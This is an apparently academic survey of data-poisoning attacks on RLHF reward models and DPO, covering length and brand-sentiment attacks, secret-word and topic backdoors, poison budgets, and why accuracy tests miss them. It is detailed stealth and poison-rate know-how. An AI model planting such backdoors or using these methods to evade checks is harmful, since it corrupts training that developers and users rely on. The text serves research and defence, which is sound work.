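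How far the effect spreads also depends on how the victim computes the reward. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares explicit reward models, which score a language model's internal representation of a response, with the implicit ones that DPO uses, which score a response by its probability. In its analysis, training an explicit model on some responses also changes the rewards of others with similar representations, even if they are worded differently. An implicit model depends more on the exact words, so raising the reward of one response may leave a paraphrase's reward unchanged or even lower it.

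Researchers trained explicit and implicit reward models from six language models, without an attacker, and tested them on paraphrased and translated responses. The explicit models were usually more accurate. The same ability to generalise would help an attacker who wants to promote an idea however the policy phrases it. If an attacker wanted to promote only one exact sentence, the effect would spread less to other responses with an implicit model, leaving less to hide.

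Implicit rewards do not reliably confine an attack, though. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied false claims promoted through user feedback. They mainly used a method that learns from single ratings, but also used DPO, and both methods use implicit rewards. The claims resurfaced in contexts very different from those of the feedback. In a test where the attacker could write directly to the training data and poisoned 10% of 2,000 examples, the model chose the false claim in 97% of multiple-choice questions and repeated it in 93% of open-ended answers. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. A claim about an invented animal uses much the same words whatever the question, which may be why it spread even though the reward depends on wording.

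## Rewarding an attribute: length, a named entity or a sentiment

When an attacker promotes one response, similar responses often gain reward too. An attacker with an attribute goal wants this spread. A company that charges by the token (a word fragment that a language model produces) profits from longer answers to every question, and an advertiser wants its brand praised in any context. Neither has a particular response in mind, and most of the responses that will have the attribute don't exist at the time of the attack. In a fixed ranking, the items are already listed, so a shop that wants all its own products to rise can name them and promote each one.

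### Measuring a preference for a property

Let a(x, y) be the amount of the attribute in response y to prompt x. It could be the response's length in tokens, or 1 if the response praises the brand and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker wants to raise

A = the chance that r(x, y) > r(x, y′), for a random prompt x and two random responses with a(x, y) > a(x, y′)

Measure A compares only responses to the same prompt, and both responses can vary, whereas Wu and colleagues' measure F compares one target with random alternatives.

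A needs a baseline, because even an unpoisoned reward model will prefer longer answers more than half the time if they tend to be better. An experimenter can either subtract the value of A for a model trained on clean data, or test pairs that differ in the attribute and as little else as possible.

### A reward model with one feature

Suppose a reward model takes account only of which response is longer. The margin of the longer response over the shorter one is then a single weight w. If honest annotators prefer the longer answer in 45% of pairs, the best fit is

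w = ln(45/55) = −0.20

An attacker flips 10% of all the pairs, choosing them from the 55% in which the shorter answer won. The longer answer then wins 55% of the poisoned comparisons, and w becomes ln(55/45), or +0.20.

Every longer response gains 0.40 in margin over a shorter one, whatever the prompt, even though the attacker hasn't targeted any particular response. When β = 0.1, this multiplies the longer response's odds over the shorter one in the optimal policy by about 55. The flip vectors that Yang and colleagues describe are all identical here, so the flips don't cancel each other out.

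With real reward models, it matters which comparisons the attacker flips. If the feature is the number of tokens, flipping a pair whose responses differ by 200 tokens shifts the data ten times as far as flipping a pair that differs by 20. Each flip also changes the weights of other features. In safety data, annotators may have rejected a long response because it was harmful, and flipping that comparison rewards harm as well as length.

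### RankPoison: making answers longer

*RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduces an attack called RankPoison. It favours flipping preference labels where the two responses differ greatly in length, and avoids flipping those where a clean reward model gives the responses very different scores. Avoiding large score differences limits the damage to safety, because flipping a comparison with score margin m changes its training loss by exactly |m|.

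They flipped 5% of the labels in a safety dataset of about 330,000 comparisons, trained a reward model on the result, and used PPO to train a LLaMA-7B policy against it. For comparison, they also flipped 5% at random, choosing only from pairs where the shorter response had won. These flips therefore also favoured length, but the pairs were selected less carefully.

| | Clean data | Random flips | RankPoison |
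|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model scores the longer response higher | 41.5% | 46.1% | 50.2% |
| Mean answer length, in tokens | 63 | 74 | 86 |
| Answers longer than the clean policy's | – | 57.1% | 73.1% |
| Reward model's safety accuracy | 69.9% | 69.9% | 69.0% |
| Harmful answers | 7.4% | 13.7% | 9.9% |

The first row is A, measured on held-out comparisons. In the one-feature example, A would rise from 0% to 100% because the sign of w decides every pair. In a real reward model, many other features affect the result, and A rose by only 9 points. The poisoned reward model had lost the clean model's preference for short answers without gaining an overall preference for long ones, yet the policy's answers grew by 36%.

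Random flips left the reward model's safety accuracy almost unchanged but nearly doubled the share of harmful answers. Accuracy on held-out comparisons was therefore a poor guide to the policy's behaviour. Wang and colleagues found a similar mismatch for length. The reward model they trained for one epoch (one pass through the data) favoured long responses more than those trained for two or three did, but it produced the policy with the shortest answers.

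Keeping the attack stealthy limited how much it lengthened answers. Without the rule that protects safety, mean length rose to 116 tokens, but 16.7% of answers were harmful. With the rule, the longer answers were not obviously worse. GPT-4 rated the poisoned and clean policies equally helpful on 70.6% of questions, the poisoned one more helpful on 17.8%, and the clean one more helpful on 11.6%.

The attack failed at a poison rate of 1% and needed at least 3%. Wu and colleagues had promoted a single response with 0.3%, though in a different dataset and with a different measure of success. The attack lengthened answers from LLaMA-13B (from 68 to 85 tokens) more than those from OPT-6.7B, an older model (from 55 to 61). On another dataset, HH-RLHF, RankPoison lengthened answers from 42 to 55 tokens, while flipping labels at random had no effect. All these experiments assumed an attacker who could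 search the whole dataset for the best labels to flip.

In a variant, Wang and colleagues flipped only comparisons whose prompt contained "How". These made up less than a quarter of the data, so flipping 5% of all comparisons meant flipping more than a fifth of the "How" comparisons.

| | Prompts with "How" | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model scores the longer response higher | 32.9% → 64.8% | 43.6% → 44.3% |
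| Mean answer length, in tokens | 65 → 81 | 62 → 71 |
| Reward model's safety accuracy | 71.0% → 60.2% | 69.7% → 70.1% |
| Harmful answers | 1.9% → 2.6% | 8.5% → 14.3% |

The reward model almost perfectly distinguished prompts with "How" from prompts without it. But the policy also wrote longer and more harmful answers to prompts without "How", probably because the same network answers both kinds of prompt.

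### Why rare attributes take fewer false comparisons

Wang and colleagues also used 5% of the labels to make the policy use more exclamation marks. Their frequency in its responses rose from 1.7% to 76.3%, a much larger change than the one in length.

The one-feature example suggests why. A comparison constrains the weight on an attribute only if the two responses differ in it. Suppose they differ in a share q of all comparisons, and honest annotators choose the response with more of the attribute in a share p of those. Flipping a share ε of all comparisons then gives

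w = ln( (p + ε/q) / (1 − p − ε/q) )

so the poison rate that matters is ε/q, not ε. Almost every pair differs in length, so q is close to 1, and flipping 5% moves p only from 45% to 50% and w from −0.20 to 0. Now suppose that only 10% of pairs differ in exclamation marks, and that annotators choose the more exclamatory response in 20% of them. The same 5% moves p from 20% to 70% and w from −1.39 to +0.85.

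As q approaches zero, the attacker has almost no labels to flip. Few honest comparisons are between an answer that praises Coca-Cola and one that doesn't, so an advertiser has to inject comparisons. These then provide nearly all the evidence about the brand in the reward model's training data, and adding unrelated honest data does little to dilute them.

Hillel and colleagues planted false financial news through user feedback and found that success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not on their share of the data. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the model chose the false headline 73% of the time, up from 34% before the attack. They attribute this to the poisoned examples all pushing in one direction, while clean feedback mostly pushes in unrelated ones.

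### Praise for a named entity

*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of such a goal. The attacker wants a language model to mention a chosen entity with a chosen sentiment as often as possible. The entities were Antifa, Coca-Cola, Pfizer, Planned Parenthood, refugees and Shell, each paired with both positive and negative sentiment.

They attacked two datasets, SHP and HH-RLHF. SHP contains about 349,000 comparisons drawn from votes on Reddit, and they added 3,500 false ones, a poison rate of 1%. HH-RLHF records conversations with an AI assistant. They took about 44,000 comparisons on helpfulness from it and added 2,000 false ones, or 4.6%. A language model wrote the poisoned replies by rewriting good replies from the dataset to include the entity. The reward model had 3 billion parameters and the policy had 11 billion.

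An attacker who wants a model to praise an entity has to reward both mentioning the entity and being positive about it, and a reward model can easily learn only one of these. Suppose a reply that praises the entity gains m + s and one that criticises it gains m − s, where m is the reward for the mention and s is the effect of the sentiment. Comparing praise of the entity with replies that don't mention it determines only the sum m + s, so m = 2 and s = 0 fit the comparisons as well as m = 0 and s = 2. If the model learns m = 2 and s = 0, it rewards criticism as much as praise.

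A contrast pair sets a reply in the wanted sentiment against one that mentions the same entity in the opposite sentiment, so m cancels and only 2s remains. When Baumgärtner and colleagues trained reward models without any contrasting replies, replies in the wanted sentiment beat the dataset's preferred replies 99.6% of the time on HH-RLHF and 98.1% on SHP. Replies in the opposite sentiment did so almost as often, 99.4% and 98.0% of the time, so the first two figures alone don't show that the attack made the models favour the wanted sentiment.

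The main experiments therefore included contrasting replies in the poisoned data and used six kinds of test pair. In the table, a "target" reply mentions the entity with the wanted sentiment, and a "contrast" reply mentions it with the opposite sentiment. "Preferred" and "rejected" replies are the dataset's originals. Each figure is the share of pairs in which the reply named first scored higher, averaged over entities and sentiments.

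| Test pair | HH-RLHF, clean → poisoned | SHP, clean → poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred against rejected | 71.8% → 71.8% | 72.6% → 72.7% |
| Target against rejected | 57.7% → 91.4% | 79.9% → 94.7% |
| Target against preferred | 22.2% → 87.8% | 64.7% → 89.8% |
| Target against contrast | 49.7% → 91.9% | 49.3% → 91.7% |
| Rejected against contrast | 42.3% → 61.1% | 20.1% → 53.9% |
| Preferred against contrast | 77.8% → 78.7% | 35.3% → 70.9% |

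Accuracy on ordinary comparisons didn't change (first row), which makes the attack hard to notice. After poisoning, target replies beat preferred ones almost equally often on the two datasets (third row). On SHP, however, they had already won 64.7% of the time before poisoning, so the attack added 25 points there and 66 on HH-RLHF. The clean SHP model favoured reworked replies whether they were positive (62.1%) or negative (67.4%), so it was probably responding to the language model's writing style rather than the sentiment.

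Length is another possible confound, but the contrast pairs rule it out. On HH-RLHF, target replies were usually longer than the preferred ones, and always picking the longer reply would have chosen the target 76.8% of the time. The same rule would have chosen the target over the contrast only 47.4% of the time, whereas the poisoned reward model did so 91.9% of the time.

The reward models were less precise about which entity to favour. Baumgärtner and colleagues replaced each entity in the target replies with a similar one, such as BP for Shell. The altered replies still beat the preferred ones 63.8% of the time on HH-RLHF and 75.4% on SHP. In the attack that promoted Coca-Cola on HH-RLHF, replies praising Coca-Cola won 97.0% of the time, and the same replies with Pepsi in its place won 86.4%, so an attack meant to promote one brand can also favour its competitor.

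### How best-of-N training amplified the preference

Baumgärtner and colleagues used best-of-N sampling, generating 32 replies to each prompt and training the policy on the highest-scoring ones. They did this three times. The table shows the percentage of replies that mentioned the entity with the wanted sentiment, for six of the 24 attacks.

| Goal | Dataset | Before best-of-N | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
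|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise refugees | HH-RLHF | 3.1 | 20.2 | 78.6 | 99.7 |
| Praise Pfizer | SHP | 29.8 | 96.1 | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| Criticise Planned Parenthood | HH-RLHF | 2.4 | 10.9 | 43.2 | 75.2 |
| Praise Coca-Cola | SHP | 3.2 | 3.8 | 5.4 | 6.1 |
| Criticise Shell | SHP | 5.3 | 6.6 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Criticise Pfizer | HH-RLHF | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Repeated selection quickly makes an attribute more common if enough replies already have it. If 3.1% of replies praise refugees, a batch of 32 has a 63% chance of containing at least one. Whenever the reward model selects such a reply, the next policy learns from it and produces more like it. At 0.6%, only about 18% of batches contain a suitable reply, so even a perfectly poisoned reward model would seldom have one to select.

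The researchers counted an attack as successful if it produced a rising trend that reached at least 10% of replies, and 18 of the 24 attacks succeeded. All six positive attacks on HH-RLHF ended above 99%, and four of the six on SHP ended above 93%. Five of the six failures had negative goals, which may be because ordinary reward models already prefer positive language. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) found that unpoisoned models gave higher scores to positive words, although its prompt asked for the "greatest thing ever", which invites positive answers. The clean HH-RLHF model fits this explanation, but the clean SHP model slightly preferred the negative replies, even though negative goals were also harder to achieve on SHP.

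The strength of the poisoned reward model also did not fully predict success. With one exception, attacks succeeded only if the reward model scored target replies above preferred ones at least 82.8% of the time. The attack rewarding praise for Coca-Cola on SHP reached 94.0% and still failed. This percentage measures how often target replies score higher, not by how much, and the policy's own replies may not resemble those in the test.

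The researchers also put target replies into the data for supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which a policy learns to imitate example answers. The policy was therefore already producing some of these replies before the reward model began selecting among them. When the researchers instead used a clean reward model to select from the poisoned policies' replies, it rarely picked one with the entity until most of them contained it. They therefore suggest taking the fine-tuning data and the preference data from separate sources. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same dependence in Llama-3 and Qwen3 models with a trigger goal. Poisoning only the fine-tuning data or only the reward model had almost no effect after PPO, but poisoning both worked.

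Successful attacks often made the policy overuse the target attribute. A policy that mentions Pfizer in nearly every answer, even in answers about unrelated topics such as bread, will quickly attract attention. This happens because an attribute goal ranks a reply with the attribute above one without it on every prompt, with no limit on where the attribute should appear. The poisoned policies also didn't always combine the named entity with the intended sentiment. The one trained to criticise Planned Parenthood on HH-RLHF mentioned it in 99.8% of replies but criticised it in only 75.2%.

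### Planted and accidental preferences

Reward models also pick up attribute preferences without any attacker. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote responses to exaggerate one attribute at a time and compared models' choices with people's. The models, which included reward models and general language models acting as judges, preferred the wordier version 60.1% of the time and the version with lists 89.5%. Across five attributes, the amount of the attribute correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choices but at −0.12 with people's.

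Small imbalances in honest data may be enough to cause this. In the training data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, when only one response contained jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time. In a one-feature model, that preference gives jargon a weight of only 0.18. But if two responses are otherwise equal, the one with jargon scores higher, so best-of-N sampling will always pick it.

Accidental preferences can also come from outside the comparisons. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces some of them to the language model that developers turn into the reward model. These preferences persisted when the researchers held the source and amount of preference data fixed. Reading every comparison would not reveal where they came from.

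A reward model can favor an attribute because of an attack or by accident, and the attribute doesn't show which. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) treats length and exclamation marks as ordinary biases of reward models, and RankPoison planted the same two attributes. An experimenter can isolate the planted part by training a second reward model on clean data and subtracting its value of A, but a developer who has only the suspect data can't train that second model.

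Checking whether a reward model is neutral may even make a poisoned model look cleaner than an unpoisoned one. The reward model that RankPoison poisoned scored the longer response higher in 50.2% of pairs, which looks unbiased, while the clean one did so in 41.5%, which looks like a bias against length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on maths problems and found a length bias in all of them, but not in the same direction. An older model rewarded wordy answers. The developers of the newer models had curated their data to remove that bias, and several of these models penalised wordy answers so much that they sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. An attacker who planted a moderate preference for length in one of these newer models could make it look better balanced.

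A more informative check uses pairs in which people's choices go against the attribute. *BiasReducer* (2026) describes a test set of real votes in which the voter preferred the shorter response, and the longer one was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that rewards length too much should do badly on these pairs, but the result would not show whether anyone planted that bias.

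Removing the preference is also harder than detecting it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, added a length penalty while training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Its answers became shorter, but also more confident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. The bias had moved to another attribute the reward model favoured. They prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can distinguish this shift from a real repair, and recommend examining what the policy produces after training. An attacker's length preference could shift the same way if a developer penalised only length.

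Some attacks target properties that have no simple surface measure, such as safety. *SAFER* (2025) identifies features inside a reward model that track safety and uses them to choose which labels to flip, at poison rates from 0.5% to 5%. Reward models trained on the flipped labels became much worse at judging safety but stayed about as good at judging ordinary chat.

An attacker may not need false labels. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) studied an organiser who uses people's past judgments to predict their answers, then decides who judges which items. Everybody answers truthfully and does the same amount of work as before. In a test on danger ratings for road videos, the organiser could raise a model's scores by 3.6 points out of 100 or lower them by 3.5. In tests on chatbot safety, the share of responses that the model flagged as unsafe rose by 5 to 63 percentage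 points, depending on the data, though in one of the four designs the rise could have been due to chance. These experiments used direct ratings rather than comparisons, but the organiser of a preference survey can also choose who answers what.

Selecting among genuine comparisons can also work. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) builds on a method that instructs a language model to be, for example, sycophantic. The method keeps only the comparisons that the model favours more with the instruction than without it. The chosen pairs look unrelated to sycophancy, yet training on them with DPO made models more sycophantic than training on a random selection, even when a different model had selected the pairs. Counting how often the preferred response has a given attribute would expose a crude attack on length, but it finds nothing unusual here because the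 attribute isn't visible in the text.

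## Preferences that change when a trigger is present

An attacker with a trigger goal changes the reward model's preferences only for prompts that contain a chosen pattern, the trigger. On all other prompts, the reward model should behave as if nobody had tampered with its data. Security researchers call this a backdoor. It helps the attacker avoid the attention that a policy would soon attract if it praised a brand in every answer.

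### Two conditions on the same pair of responses

Take a prompt x and two responses, y⁺ and y⁻, where honest annotators would prefer y⁺ whether or not the prompt contains the trigger. Let x + t be the prompt with the trigger added, and let m be the margin of the better response:

m(x) = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)

The attacker wants

m(x) > 0 and m(x + t) < 0

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) states the goal with the same two inequalities. Either is easy to satisfy alone. An unpoisoned reward model satisfies m(x) > 0 for most pairs, and flipping every label in the dataset would make m(x + t) negative for most pairs. The attacker has to satisfy both for the same pair, so the goal itself includes stealth.

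A direct test scores the same two responses twice, with and without the trigger. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) does this and skips pairs that the reward model already gets wrong without the trigger. The matching measure is

B = the chance that m(x + t) < 0, given that m(x) > 0

Accuracy on triggered prompts is a rougher measure. If a reward model is right about 74% of pairs and the trigger reverses every preference, its accuracy falls to 26% rather than zero, because the reversal also corrects its mistakes. An accuracy of 50% could mean the trigger reversed half the preferences or made the reward model choose at random.

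### Why one score per item is not enough

A fixed ranking can't put item A above item B without the trigger and below it with the trigger, because each item has only one score. The ranker pools triggered votes with the rest. Suppose A wins 75% of ordinary votes against B, and an attacker replaces 5% of the votes with triggered ones that B always wins. A's share falls to about 71% and its score lead over B shrinks from 1.10 to 0.91, whether or not the trigger is present.

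The scores would have to depend on context to express a trigger. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025), a language model reads a prompt and outputs a Bradley–Terry score for every chatbot on the leaderboard, so each prompt has its own ranking. The ordinary method ignores the prompt and gives the ranking that fits best on average. With prompt-dependent scores, a trigger in the prompt could reverse the order of two items, although the list of items is still fixed.

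A reward model already takes the prompt as input, but it also has to combine prompt and response in the right way. Let h(y) be 1 if the response is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and let t(x) be 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. A term in t(x) alone would cancel in every comparison, so the reward needs a product of the two features:

r(x, y) = a · h(y) + b · t(x) · h(y)

The harmful response's margin over the harmless one is a without the trigger and a + b with it. The attacker needs a to be negative and a + b to be positive.

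Comparisons without the trigger determine a, and comparisons with it determine a + b. If no honest annotator uses the trigger, the attacker supplies all the evidence about a + b. The attacker's comparisons all favour the harmful response, so even a few would push a + b up without limit, like the score of an item that has won every comparison. The honest data would still determine a. A real language model has no ready-made feature for the trigger and must learn one from the poisoned comparisons, so the poison rate still matters.

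In *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) put the trigger in the response. They attached a fixed word or sentence to responses in 1% of the training data and labelled those responses as preferred. In tests on four datasets, responses that should have lost won 82% to 91% of the time when they contained the trigger. The average accuracy of a LLaMA-7B reward model on clean data fell only slightly, from 75.3% to 74.6% with the word and 75.2% with the sentence.

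Shen and colleagues call this a backdoor, but it fits the definition of an attribute goal. It requires only a single weight on the phrase, and policy training could raise the reward by putting the phrase into every answer. Shen and colleagues doubt that the attack is practical, because most institutions guard their training data.

### Reversing a reward model with 212 comparisons

In 2023, Rando and Tramèr tested a prompt trigger on the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which has about 42,500 comparisons. For each comparison, the same annotator wrote the prompt and chose between two responses, so a dishonest annotator could write harmful prompts ending in a secret word and always choose the more harmful response. Rando and Tramèr simulated this by adding the word to randomly chosen prompts and reversing their labels. This attack requires more access than flipping labels alone,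 because the attacker must also control part of the prompt.

The reward models were trained from LLaMA-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The table shows how often each gave the higher score to the response the original annotator had preferred.

| Poison rate | 7B, no trigger | 7B, trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
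| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

Poisoning 0.5% of the data, or 212 comparisons, cut average accuracy on triggered prompts from 75% to 44%. A complete reversal would put the 7B model at about 26%. The 212 comparisons caused roughly two-thirds of that drop, and poisoning 5% of the data caused almost all of it. Accuracy without the trigger stayed within two points of its starting value even when 10% of the data was poisoned, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the attack.

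Rando and Tramèr also found that as the poison rate rose, the reward model increasingly favoured the harmful response in the pairs where it had most strongly favoured the harmless one. The trigger was therefore reversing the preference and not just adding noise.

It made little difference which comparisons the attacker poisoned. Rando and Tramèr tried poisoning only the most harmful conversations and only those about one topic, murder. Both did worse than random selection at a poisoning rate of 0.5% and better at 3%. RankPoison, however, was much more effective at favouring longer answers when its labels were chosen carefully. Selection may matter less here because every comparison with a trigger pushes in the same direction. Six other triggers, including a single symbol and a long made-up word, gave similar results.

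### Why the policy is harder to change

Changing the policy took about ten times as much poisoned data. Rando and Tramèr used PPO to train 7B and 13B policies against the poisoned 7B reward models, and compared their answers to 224 prompts with and without the trigger. They removed the trigger from the prompts before a clean reward model scored the answers, so the scores could differ only if the answers did. Answers to prompts with the trigger became clearly more harmful only when at least 5% of the data (about 2,100 comparisons) was poisoned. The threshold was the same for both policy sizes, and their answers to ordinary prompts stayed as harmless as before.

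In theory, the optimal policy would amplify the reversed margin. But the reward model learns directly from the attacker's labels, while PPO can reinforce only answers the policy produces, which the attacker neither writes nor labels.

Suppose the policy gives a harmful answer to 2% of triggered prompts, and training uses each of the 42,500 prompts once. At a poison rate of 0.5%, training includes 212 triggered prompts, and the policy produces about four harmful answers that the reward model can reward. At 5%, it produces about 40. On all the other prompts, the reward model rewards harmless answers, and this training updates the same network.

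Rando and Tramèr's results partly support this explanation. At 4%, the 7B reward model's accuracy on triggered prompts had already fallen to 30.4%, close to the 28.2% it reached at 5%, yet the policy changed only at 5%. Training for two epochs made the attack work at 3%. The policy then saw about 2,550 triggered prompts, but the effect was weaker than after one epoch at 5%, when it saw only 2,100, so the number of triggered prompts can't be the whole explanation. The reward model trained at 3% was also less completely reversed, so it probably gave a weaker signal.

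An attack limited to one topic also worked at a 3% poisoning rate. Prompts about murder that contained the trigger produced harmful answers, but the effect spread only a little to other kinds of harm.

Rando and Tramèr suggest another reason for the policy's resistance. Annotators often disagree, so RLHF has to tolerate wrong labels, and this tolerance may also protect it from poisoning. However, the reward model learns directly from those labels, and 0.5% poisoning was enough to change it.

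The 5% threshold also depends on Rando and Tramèr's assumption that developers reuse the reward model's prompts to train the policy. If developers used other prompts, the policy would never see the trigger during PPO, so it would never be rewarded for triggered answers.

Later experiments found a lower threshold for some models. In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) poisoned 1% of the data with a secret word and trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2B with PPO. The model gave harmful answers to 62.5% of violent requests containing the word. It also did so for 22.7% of ordinary prompts, so PPO probably had plenty of harmful answers to reinforce. The two thresholds aren't directly comparable because Dutta and colleagues had a language model judge harm, while Rando and Tramèr used reward scores.

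### Splitting the poison between training stages

An attacker who also poisons the supervised fine-tuning data can make harmful answers more common before PPO begins. Sanderson and colleagues studied this with an ordinary sentence as the trigger. They replaced 90 of the 4,500 refusals in their fine-tuning data (2%) with harmful answers to prompts containing the trigger. The fine-tuned models then gave harmful answers to more than 90% of new harmful questions with the trigger and almost none without it.

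Clean DPO or PPO afterwards brought the triggered rate back to nearly zero, but the harmful behaviour returned if an attacker had also poisoned the preference data. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean training deactivates the backdoor without erasing it, and that testing each stage separately underestimates the danger.

Sanderson and colleagues' results conflict with Rando and Tramèr's in two ways. Rando and Tramèr found that fine-tuning alone, even with 10% of the data poisoned, did not produce a trigger that worked on new prompts, and they credited reinforcement learning with making the trigger generalize. They also poisoned the fine-tuning data in their main experiments but reported that the attack worked without this, whereas Sanderson and colleagues found that poisoning 5% of the reward model's comparisons did almost nothing by itself. The studies used different models, triggers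 and fine-tuning data, and neither shows which of these explains the conflicting results.

DPO is easier to attack because it fits the policy directly to the false labels. The table gives results for the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B. The last column shows roughly how many records the attacker has to falsify, assuming the full set of 42,500 comparisons.

| Fine-tuning refusals poisoned | DPO comparisons poisoned | Harmful answers with the trigger | False records |
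|---|---|---|---|
| up to 4% | 0% | 0% | up to 180 |
| 0% | 1.5% | 92.8% | 640 |
| 0% | 2% | 100% | 850 |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% | 450 |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% | 300 |

Sanderson and colleagues add the percentages together, so they treat 0.5% plus 1% as the same budget as 1.5% in DPO alone. But the percentages refer to datasets of very different sizes. Splitting the poison worked better and used about 30% fewer false records. The researchers also describe the combination in the last row as a larger budget than 0.5% plus 1%, although it involves fewer records. Its weaker result therefore doesn't show that an attacker wastes effort by concentrating on fine-tuning.

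With PPO, the 1.7B model resisted the attack even when the attacker poisoned both stages. The order of the stages also matters. A clean DPO stage between fine-tuning and PPO largely suppressed the trigger planted in fine-tuning, and a poisoned reward model could no longer restore it. A trigger planted during DPO survived into PPO. In another test, one attacker planted a trigger in fine-tuning and a second, independent attacker planted a different one in DPO. When a prompt contained both triggers, the model behaved almost exactly as it did with the DPO trigger alone.

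Sanderson and colleagues left out training with rule-checked rewards, where a program checks whether a mathematical answer is correct or code passes its tests. This kind of training has no preference labels for an attacker to falsify. It works only when a program can check the answer, so it can't replace human comparisons on questions such as when to refuse. An attacker can also still poison the training prompts. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted a trigger using poisoned prompts that made up less than 2% of the training set.

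### When the trigger is an ordinary topic

Only someone who knows a secret trigger word can make use of it, but if the trigger is an ordinary topic, other users activate it without knowing. Adding or removing a topic changes the question, so the conditions with and without the trigger apply to different groups of prompts. The attacker wants the usual preferences on prompts outside the topic and the reverse on prompts about it. RankPoison's variant for prompts containing "How" also divided prompts into two groups, but the preference it targeted was for response length.

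Entezami and Naseh (2025), in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, consider software that secretly changes the data its users train on. It uses a classifier to find comparisons about a chosen topic and flips the labels on only those comparisons. In their experiment, the topic was hate speech, which appeared in 25% of 6,192 comparisons.

A common topic takes far more flips than a secret word, because honest comparisons about it are already in the data. Suppose honest annotators choose the harmless response in a share p of the comparisons on the topic, and the attacker flips a random share f of them. The harmless response then wins a share

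p · (1 − f) + (1 − p) · f

If p is above one half, this value falls below one half only when f is also above one half. So for a topic that covers 25% of the data, the attacker has to flip more than 12.5% of all comparisons to reverse the preference. Using a secret word as the trigger, Rando and Tramèr achieved most of the reversal in the 7B reward model by poisoning 0.5% of comparisons.

A common trigger topic also makes the attack harder to hide, because the topic appears in ordinary test data. The table gives the accuracy of Entezami and Naseh's two small reward models on the HH-RLHF test set.

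| Share of the topic's labels flipped | DistilBERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65.7% | 66.7% |
| 25% | 63.7% | 65.6% |
| 50% | 62.7% | 66.0% |
| 75% | 59.9% | 63.0% |
| 100% | 59.1% | 63.4% |

Overall accuracy can't show whether both conditions hold, because a drop of 6.7 points could come from a nearly complete reversal on the topic or from smaller losses on every kind of prompt.

Entezami and Naseh also report that the poisoned reward models gave higher rewards to test texts related to hate speech, and infer that the models encourage such content. This is weak evidence, because a poisoned model could score every response higher and still rank them in the same order.

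Their test of the policies is more informative, because the same clean reward model scores every policy's answers to the same prompts. Flipping a quarter of the topic's labels, about 6% of the whole dataset, shifted the scores noticeably. However, the policies were versions of GPT-2 with fewer than a billion parameters, and the size and pattern of the shift varied between them.

Dutta and colleagues chose a narrower class of prompts, violent requests written in an angry tone. They write the goal for the policy as a maximum with a limit:

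maximise the chance of a harmful answer to a prompt in the class, while keeping that chance at or below γ for normal prompts

A trigger that covers a class of prompts also has to work on wordings that weren't in the poisoned data. Dutta and colleagues used angry phrases as a trigger and measured success separately on phrases that weren't in the training data. With DPO and 1% of the data poisoned, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 69.3% of violent requests with phrases from training, 71.7% of those with new phrases, and 23.7% of normal prompts. When the trigger was a secret word instead, the model gave harmful answers to 71.0% of requests containing that word but only 47.8% of those with new angry phrases.

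### Legitimate preferences that also reverse

Good reward models also reverse their preferences when the context changes. A doctor and a patient may need different answers to the same medical question. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) use the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen's distinction between value judgments that are meant to hold in all circumstances ("basic") and those that aren't ("non-basic"). They argue that many, perhaps most, of annotators' comparisons are non-basic.

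Pitis and colleagues tested whether reward models use context by building a dataset in which every preference reverses when the context changes. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response is better for a user who wants nutritional facts and history, and the other is better for a user who wants the economic effects. Without the context, models chose correctly 49% to 52% of the time, about the same as chance. With a one-sentence description of what the user wanted, accuracy ranged from 68% to 98.5%, and the best result came from a reward model the researchers had trained on similar examples.

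The preferences in this dataset have the same form as a backdoor, because an addition to the prompt reverses the ranking of the same two responses. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) measures success in almost the same way as B. It reverses some of a user's past choices in the context, then measures the share of the reward model's correct predictions that change to match. A high share is a good result in this test, because it shows that the reward model's predictions depend on the user's choices.

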